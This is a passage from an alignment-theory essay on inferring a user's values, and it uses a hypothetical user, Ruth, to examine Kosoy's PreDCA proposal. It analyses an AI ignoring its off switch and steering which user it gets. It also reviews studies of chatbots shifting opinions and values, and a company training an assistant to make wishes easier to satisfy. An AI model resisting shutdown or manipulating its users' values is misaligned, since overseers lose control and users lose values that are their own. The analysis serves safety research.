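
### Parts of life the AI should leave alone

By Kosoy's rule for inferring goals, "keep the tomatoes alive" was a very good explanation of what Ruth did in the greenhouse that summer. An AI that adopted this goal might take over the watering, since it would water the plants better than she did. Nothing she did that summer shows that she wanted to do the work herself, because nobody offered to do it for her.

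Her whole policy contains better evidence. She would have turned down a neighbour's offer to take over, or an automatic watering system. Adding "by her own efforts" makes the goal longer to describe, but the AI should still infer the longer goal, because she would refuse help in many different situations. The AI is less likely to miss this wish than to miss Derek's dislike of trickery, which he seldom acted on.

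The AI then has to know what would count as leaving the greenhouse alone. It manages the rest of the estate, so it affects the water supply, the insects, and how much free time Ruth has. If she minded only about who handles the plants, the AI could quietly make her hobby easy by arranging for the local shop to stock seeds that never fail. If she minded about every effect, the AI could hardly manage the estate at all. Comparing the greenhouse with how it would be if the AI did nothing would also prevent the AI from protecting it from a neighbour's AI.

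Ruth probably wants the AI not to steer what happens in there. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective comes close to this, because it would give the AI no incentive to interfere. Some side effects would remain, but Ruth may not mind those. She may mind more that, as with Derek's poetry, the AI would also have no incentive to help if she asked.

### Experiences that have to be the user's own

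Ruth's wish to swim at dawn raises a problem that Kosoy mentions in discussing how one agent can pursue another's goals. In the simplest theories, an agent's utility function scores its own actions and observations. Ruth's would score what she does, sees and feels. The AI has different actions and observations, so it needs a translation *f* that turns each of its possible histories into one of hers:

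AI's score for its own history *h* = *U*_Ruth(*f*(*h*))

Suppose the AI sends a robot with a camera and a temperature sensor into the sea. The translation matches the robot's record to what Ruth would have done and felt on a swim, so the AI gets the highest score even though she is still asleep. Kosoy points out that an AI having the apparent experience of a person enjoying themselves is very different from the person having that experience. Under the same translation, poems that the AI wrote could count as Derek's.

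In Kosoy's other version, the AI acts alongside Ruth, observes what she observes, and tries to raise the score of her experiences. Ruth now has to have the experience herself, but a headset that could fool her would score as well as the sea. Kosoy therefore calls this version an experience machine, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined device that gives people any experience they like. It is also unclear how an AI could observe everything a person experiences.

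The AI could avoid both mistakes by scoring what happens in the world instead of anyone's observations. People already have many wishes about things they never observe directly, such as how many people have malaria. One workaround is to give each set of observations the average score of the worlds that could have produced it. But Ruth and the AI make different kinds of observation, and Kosoy argues that without a natural set of starting beliefs covering both kinds, we can't even say that their preferences agree.

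Infra-Bayesian physicalism provides a common language, because it describes the world in terms of the programs the world is running. Ruth's wish might then be for the world to run her program with cold water and a sunrise as its input. The robot's swim no longer counts, since the robot isn't running Ruth's program. The headset could still count, because it gives her the same input, unless her values also refer to the sea itself. A detailed simulation of Ruth swimming might count too. In Kosoy's theory, an agent should expect to experience any simulation that runs its program, but Ruth may not be satisfied with a swim simulated on a server while her body was in bed.

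The theory also can't count an extra program running in the world as bad, so translating Ruth's values could lose some of them. Most theories of agency give the agent a special place in its picture of the world. Kosoy has considered an alternative, a "transcartesian" agent, which would give that place to the user. An AI that modelled the world from Ruth's point of view might need much less translation to understand that she wants to be the one swimming. Kosoy said the idea was at a very early stage.

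### When the user foresaw what the AI would do

Ruth switched the AI on because she expected it to behave a certain way, and that expectation may already have changed what she wants. Suppose it is well known that AIs of this kind ignore the off switch when they think their user's old values favour carrying on. Ruth minds this at first, but over a few months she gets used to it. By the time she starts her own AI, she no longer wants an off switch. The AI checks her values at the anchor point, finds no wish for one, and ignores the switch.

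Kosoy measures influence by what the user's observations would reveal about the AI's action if it acted at random at some moment. What Ruth read last month would reveal nothing about a random action next week, so on a simple reading the AI has not yet influenced her. But she read a prediction of how the AI's program would behave, and an accurate prediction would have been different if the program behaved differently. By the test in infra-Bayesian physicalism, the world is to that extent already running the program. Kosoy's later account of causation, in which the results of one computation can control the input of another, seems to cover this kind of influence and could put Ruth's anchor point before she read the prediction.

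PreDCA's definition of a precursor also gives some protection. When the AI works out which programs the world is running, it does not assume that it will follow any particular policy. An agent that exists only under some of the AI's policies therefore doesn't count as running and can't be a precursor. This prevents the AI from creating its own user. But Ruth would exist whatever the AI did, and only her change of mind about the switch depends on the AI's policy.

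One could try to extend the rule to Ruth, as Kosoy does to people the AI has modified. The Ruth who has given up on the off switch might then count as a new agent who exists only because of how the AI was going to behave, and the AI would have to serve the earlier Ruth, who wanted a switch. Or Ruth may instead be the same program after reading the prediction, which is just another input. The AI would then infer her goals from her whole policy, including what she would have done if she had never read the prediction. It might still infer that she wants a switch, but it could also mistake her resignation for what she really wanted, as it could with Bob's response to the videos.

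Being predictable can also make an AI more obedient. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, an accurate predictor has put money in a box only if it predicted that you would take that box and leave a second one. Infra-Bayesian agents choose a whole policy and take such predictions into account. Kosoy suggests that the user's decision to create the AI may likewise depend on a prediction of how the AI will behave.

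Suppose Ruth will switch the AI on only if she predicts that it will obey her, and her predictions are right 90 per cent of the time. By her values, the AI expects to score 100 if it runs and obeys, 120 if it runs and disobeys, and 0 if she never switches it on.

- A policy of obeying is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90.
- A policy of disobeying is worth 0.1 × 120 = 12.

Obeying is the better policy as long as Ruth's predictions are right more than about 55 per cent of the time. This gives the AI a reason to defer to her even if her values don't otherwise demand it. But if the AI is much more intelligent than Ruth, she may well be unable to predict it that accurately, and then the reason disappears.

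Unfortunately, the same kind of reasoning could let an AI influence who its user will be. Suppose Ruth wants a wild meadow, and the AI can make one that she would score at 60. Her neighbour wants a neat lawn, and the AI can make one that the neighbour would score at 100. Only one of them will get the AI. Ruth will take it if she expects it to obey the off switch. Otherwise it will go to the neighbour, who doesn't care about the switch. If the AI compares these scores directly, it does better with a policy of ignoring the switch, because that policy gets it the user who is easier to satisfy.

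The definition of a precursor does not prevent this, because Ruth and her neighbour both exist whatever the AI's policy is, either could have prevented it from running, and nobody's values have changed. Designers could instead make the AI take its user as given when it chooses a policy. It would then gain nothing by attracting the neighbour. But it would also ignore the chance that Ruth would never have switched it on, and it would again estimate that disobeying her is worth 120, compared with 100 for obeying.

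## Whether a time before influence exists and can be known

In the example so far, no machine had influenced Ruth's values before she came to her AI, except through one prediction she read. Few real users will be like her, because more than a billion people already use AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults said they use it every day. The study's own participants talked to a chatbot over several sessions, and they felt closer to it over time and volunteered more about themselves.

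Kosoy's anchor point comes before one particular AI begins to influence the user. If Ruth talks to chatbots every day for five years and then switches on a new system, the anchor point falls at the end of those five years. The target will include any effect the chatbots had on her values.

Influence from earlier AIs matters more if it changed the user's values than if it changed only her beliefs. Suppose a chatbot has convinced Ruth that a harmless spray will kill her bees. If the new AI has the correct facts and can infer that she avoids the spray only to protect the bees, it can still serve that goal. But if the chatbot has made her stop caring about bees, the new AI will have no reason to protect them.

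### How far AI changes people's opinions

Most of the large experiments measure opinions about policy, which depend on both beliefs and values. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human trying to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

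In the first two experiments, the AI moved people's ratings by about 14 points more than the comparison chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8 points. Of the people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without those limits, and 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were hardly more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. This suggests that the AI mainly changed people's beliefs, although a new belief about a policy can also change how much someone cares about it.

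Most of the persuasive effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose follow-up was the longest of these studies, found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) that 36 to 42 per cent of it remained after a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with a video of a human advocate, both arguing for immigration, among 5,198 people.

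| Experiment | Persuader | Follow-up | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* | chatbot | 5 weeks | 0.363 scale points | 0.206 |
| Same experiment | human on video | 5 weeks | 0.349 scale points | 0.196 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI | 5–10 months | 12.9 percentage points | 1.9 |
| Same experiments | humans | 5–10 months | 7.3 percentage points | 0.4 (not detectable) |

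Two points out of a hundred is a small effect for one conversation, and these AIs were instructed to persuade, which an ordinary assistant usually isn't. But people who use AI every day have hundreds of conversations a year. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

AI also affects what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour such as signing petitions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, while professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.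 But the original donations remain on record, so an AI inferring Ruth's values from her past behaviour could mistake a gift a chatbot talked her into for a sign of what she cares about.

### Influence that people don't notice

A writing assistant can change people's opinions without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, and this affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

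*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. If someone typed "In my view", the assistant might complete the sentence with an argument against the death penalty. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who had the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. That figure includes people who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

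*Reactive Writers* (2026) may help explain this. It describes how people who write with AI stop searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the ideas on the screen. If Ruth drafts a letter about her estate this way, she may never find out what she would have thought of by herself.

Warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after they used it, did not reduce its influence. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that, in a medical task, stressing how often the AI was wrong led people to follow fewer of its incorrect suggestions and pick up less of its bias. The results may differ because a medical recommendation can be plainly wrong, which gives people who have been warned something to check, while an argument about the death penalty can be one-sided even when it is accurate.

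If people can't tell which of their opinions came from an AI, designers can't remove the influence by asking them. Ruth would sincerely report the assistant's view as her own.

### Evidence about values

The experiments that come closest to measuring values are much smaller. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. A chatbot then tried to raise ratings below five and lower ratings above five. The low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 two weeks later. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot barely changed, though people found the two chatbots equally convincing.

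Some of the change in ratings may not be due to the chatbot, because it always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on a second attempt anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out. But the ratings in their comparison condition started at an average of about 5.4, too close to the middle to drift much. A person may also judge the manager less harshly because they have thought of an excuse for him, while caring about fairness as much as before.

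*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used a measure less tied to single cases. Its 124 participants answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, some of them discussed the dilemmas with a language model that had a programmed moral outlook, and two weeks after that everyone answered alone again. The researchers used all 20 answers to estimate how inclined each person was to follow moral rules and how inclined to weigh consequences. A change in that balance would be better evidence of changed values than a new opinion about one manager.

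*Who's in Charge?* measured how often people leave moral judgements to an AI, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, in which users systematically left moral questions to the AI, for example by telling it that they trusted only its ethical guidance. Personal topics carried more risk. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

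When users left moral questions to the AI, they nearly always asked for its verdict and seldom disputed it. In conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate and severe cases of all kinds became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the kinds of people sending feedback may have changed.

They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In about 0.05 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted view of reality, and in about 0.02 per cent they had acted in ways that didn't fit their own values. They found no distorted value judgements, but their method could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed would not regret the change, so the method would miss the most complete cases.

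There is good evidence that AI can change people's opinions, but much less evidence that it has changed what they value for its own sake.

### Parents, advertisers and earlier AIs

Even without chatbots, other things would have influenced Ruth's values. Kanwal and Tran cite research suggesting that the conditions people grow up in shape their core values, and that tools and media affect what they notice and so what they come to want. Feminist scholars and scholars of race argue that we can't take people's preferences about work or obedience at face value if those preferences formed under unequal conditions.

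If an AI learns Ruth's values from a time before it could influence her, it has no incentive to change her, even if an advertisement she saw as a child gave her a lasting love of lawns. But this doesn't ensure that the AI serves values that are her own. If another system had already converted Bob to conspiracy theories, an AI anchored to his values after that would keep showing him conspiracy videos. People may accept their parents' influence on their values and still object to this, because the other system converted Bob to raise its own score.

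Earlier AIs also differ from parents in who controls them. Suppose a company runs Ruth's current assistant and plans to sell her an anchored AI next year. The new AI will have no incentive to change her, but the company will benefit if her wishes are easy to satisfy by then, and it can train the current assistant to make them so. Replacing one assistant with the next then effectively resets the anchor point. Even without any such plan, each new system would inherit the side effects the last one had on her wishes.

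Designers could put the anchor point before Ruth first used any AI, but they would then have to ignore everything she had learned since and rely on older evidence. They would also have to decide what counts as AI, since recommender systems were choosing people's videos long before chatbots became popular. This approach would not work for somebody who has used chatbots since childhood, because their only values from before AI are those of a small child, and nobody would want a powerful system to pursue those for life.

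Alternatively, the AI could keep the later anchor point and subtract the earlier systems' effects on Ruth. But it would then have to estimate who she would have become without those systems, which brings in all the difficulties of a counterfactual target.

### Lost and faked traces

Even if Ruth had suitable values at the anchor point, the AI can't go back and observe them. It has to infer them from the traces that remain, such as photographs, purchases, messages and the way she arranged her house. A reader of Soto's summary of PreDCA pointed out that people can destroy or fake such traces.

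Soto replied that the AI would build a model of the whole physical world, including its past, and look at what Ruth did in it, rather than depend on a few particular traces. Forging a diary also leaves traces, in the ink, in the forger's memory and in the shop that sold the notebook. An AI capable enough to be dangerous should notice them and work out what really happened. Another reader added that the AI needs only a good understanding of the person's preferences, not a perfect copy of their life.

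The objector granted that everything is connected but asked whether enough information about the past would survive, since blowing up many things at once might destroy more than anyone could recover from elsewhere. Soto answered that an AI too weak to reconstruct the past would probably be weak in other ways, and people could easily switch it off. He conceded that PreDCA might be slightly more dangerous for very capable systems if accurate reconstruction turned out to be physically impossible.

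That concession seems more important than he suggests. Reconstructing one woman's wishes from thirty years ago takes a different skill from engineering or persuasion, and it depends on evidence that intelligence can't replace. If Ruth burned her only letters about the estate and never spoke of it to anyone, even an AI that was brilliant at everything else might have to guess.

Faked evidence is a more serious threat once an anchored AI controls anything valuable. The AI would have no reason to distort the evidence if it learned in the right way, but Ruth's brother might. If the AI will manage her estate by her old wishes, a convincing set of fake old letters could be worth more to him than a forged will. He might have his own AI help write them, and Ruth's AI would then need to be good enough to detect the forgeries.

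Authentic records can also mislead. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who let an AI write their messages to partners and relatives, sent them, and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Ruth's sent messages may include years of AI-written ones. These are authentic records of what she did, but an assistant chose the words and made some of the decisions.

### Several sets of values that fit the same behaviour

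Even with a complete and honest record of what Ruth did, the AI would still have to work out why she did it. Suppose she carries her seedlings indoors on a cold evening, which takes 3 points of effort. She might think there is a 10 per cent chance of frost and value the seedlings at 50 points, or think the chance is 50 per cent and value them at 10. In both cases she expects to lose 5 points by leaving them out, which is more than the effort of carrying them in.

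The difference matters to an AI that knows the real chance is 10 per cent. If the seedlings are worth 50 points to her, bringing them in saves 5 points on average, which justifies the effort. If they are worth 10, bringing them in saves only 1, and the AI should leave them where they are.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy notes that some ways of changing an agent's beliefs and utility function together leave its decisions the same. She suggests that an AI inferring both should therefore aim to recover only their product. The product may be enough to predict what Ruth would do with any evidence she could take in, including a better weather forecast. It is less clear that it would be enough for an AI acting on evidence she could never follow. Knowing only the product also makes the effects of earlier chatbots harder to identify, because the AI may be unable to tell whether they changed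 what she believed or what she wanted.

Ruth's mistakes add to the ambiguity. Suppose she eats carefully except at parties, where she has three slices of cake. She may want to be healthy and keep slipping, or she may want to be healthy except at parties. Kosoy's rule for inferring goals scores a goal higher if it has a shorter description and if it fits the person's behaviour more closely. If the exception takes 12 more bits to describe and makes Ruth's behaviour 2¹² (about 4,000) times harder to match by luck, the two goals score equally, and the rule gives an AI no basis for choosing between keeping cake away from her at parties and baking it for her.

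The lengths also depend on the programming language the AI uses to write its descriptions. Switching languages changes each length by at most a fixed number of bits, but each bit doubles or halves the odds, so a change of ten bits could turn even odds into about a thousand to one. Kosoy expects the choice of language to matter less for programs that pursue goals very effectively. At the other extreme, she says, there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock. People fall somewhere in between, and nobody has shown how close they are to either extreme.

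Kosoy hoped to show that the ambiguity disappears at least for perfect agents. Her *uniqueness conjecture* concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable world, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the best policy. The conjecture was that if one policy is ideal in this sense for two different computable utility functions, the functions must be *locally equivalent*. Roughly, this means that among histories with a long enough beginning in common, they differ only in their scale and zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. She didn't claim anything stronger because a few small changes in reward might not change what the agent does.

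Kosoy has since added a note that the conjecture is false as stated, although other versions might be true. One difficulty for any version is a utility function that gives every history the same score. Every policy is ideal under that function, so it fits whatever Ruth does. Kosoy's rule for inferring goals already gives such a function little weight, because any random policy scores just as well under it. A repaired conjecture would need to exclude it and any less obvious cases.

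Proving a better version of the conjecture would still leave a gap, because the conjecture is about perfect agents whose starting beliefs the AI already knows, while PSI has to infer the values of imperfect people. No theorem currently guarantees that a person's behaviour determines their values, even if the AI knows what they would do in every situation.

This ambiguity does no harm when every plausible account of Ruth's values leads to the same action, such as watering her tomatoes. But a very capable AI could offer her futures unlike anything she had ever faced, and two accounts that lead to the same actions in her garden might imply completely different choices among those futures.

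### Whether people have utility functions at all

The objection that people have no utility functions usually rests on findings in behavioural economics that people's choices are inconsistent in many ways. No single utility function can fit inconsistent choices exactly.

Kosoy finds this unconvincing. She suspects that many of the experiments wouldn't replicate. More importantly, she argues, people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational. When they learn they have been making a mistake, they change what they do, unless the mistake is too minor to be worth the trouble. She concludes from this that the mistakes come from limited information and thinking power, from errors that would shrink under better conditions, or from noise, and are not part of what people want.

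Kosoy also defends maximising expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few conditions acts as if they were maximising the average of some utility function. Critics often attack one of these conditions. Kosoy answers that the theorem supports the model without conclusively proving it, and that the better evidence is the amount of successful theory built on the model, including control theory and game theory. She would take an objection more seriously if it came with a better alternative, or with a concrete problem that expected utility could not solve.

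This is a reasonable way to choose a research programme, but her argument about mistakes is incomplete. A patient who learns that their view of a treatment depends on whether the doctor mentions survival or death will see that their two answers conflict, but not which one to give up. Similarly, Kanwal and Tran describe people who plan to wait for a larger reward while both are far off, then take the smaller one when it becomes available. Some of them would call this weakness, and others would say the plan was unrealistic.

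Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that choosing something makes people value it more, especially if their preference was weak or uncertain. If so, some of a person's values don't exist until they have to choose. Suppose that, at the anchor point, Ruth had never thought about whether she would rather leave the estate to her children or open it to the public. Her program would still return an answer to any question the AI imagined asking her, but the answer might depend on how the AI worded the question.
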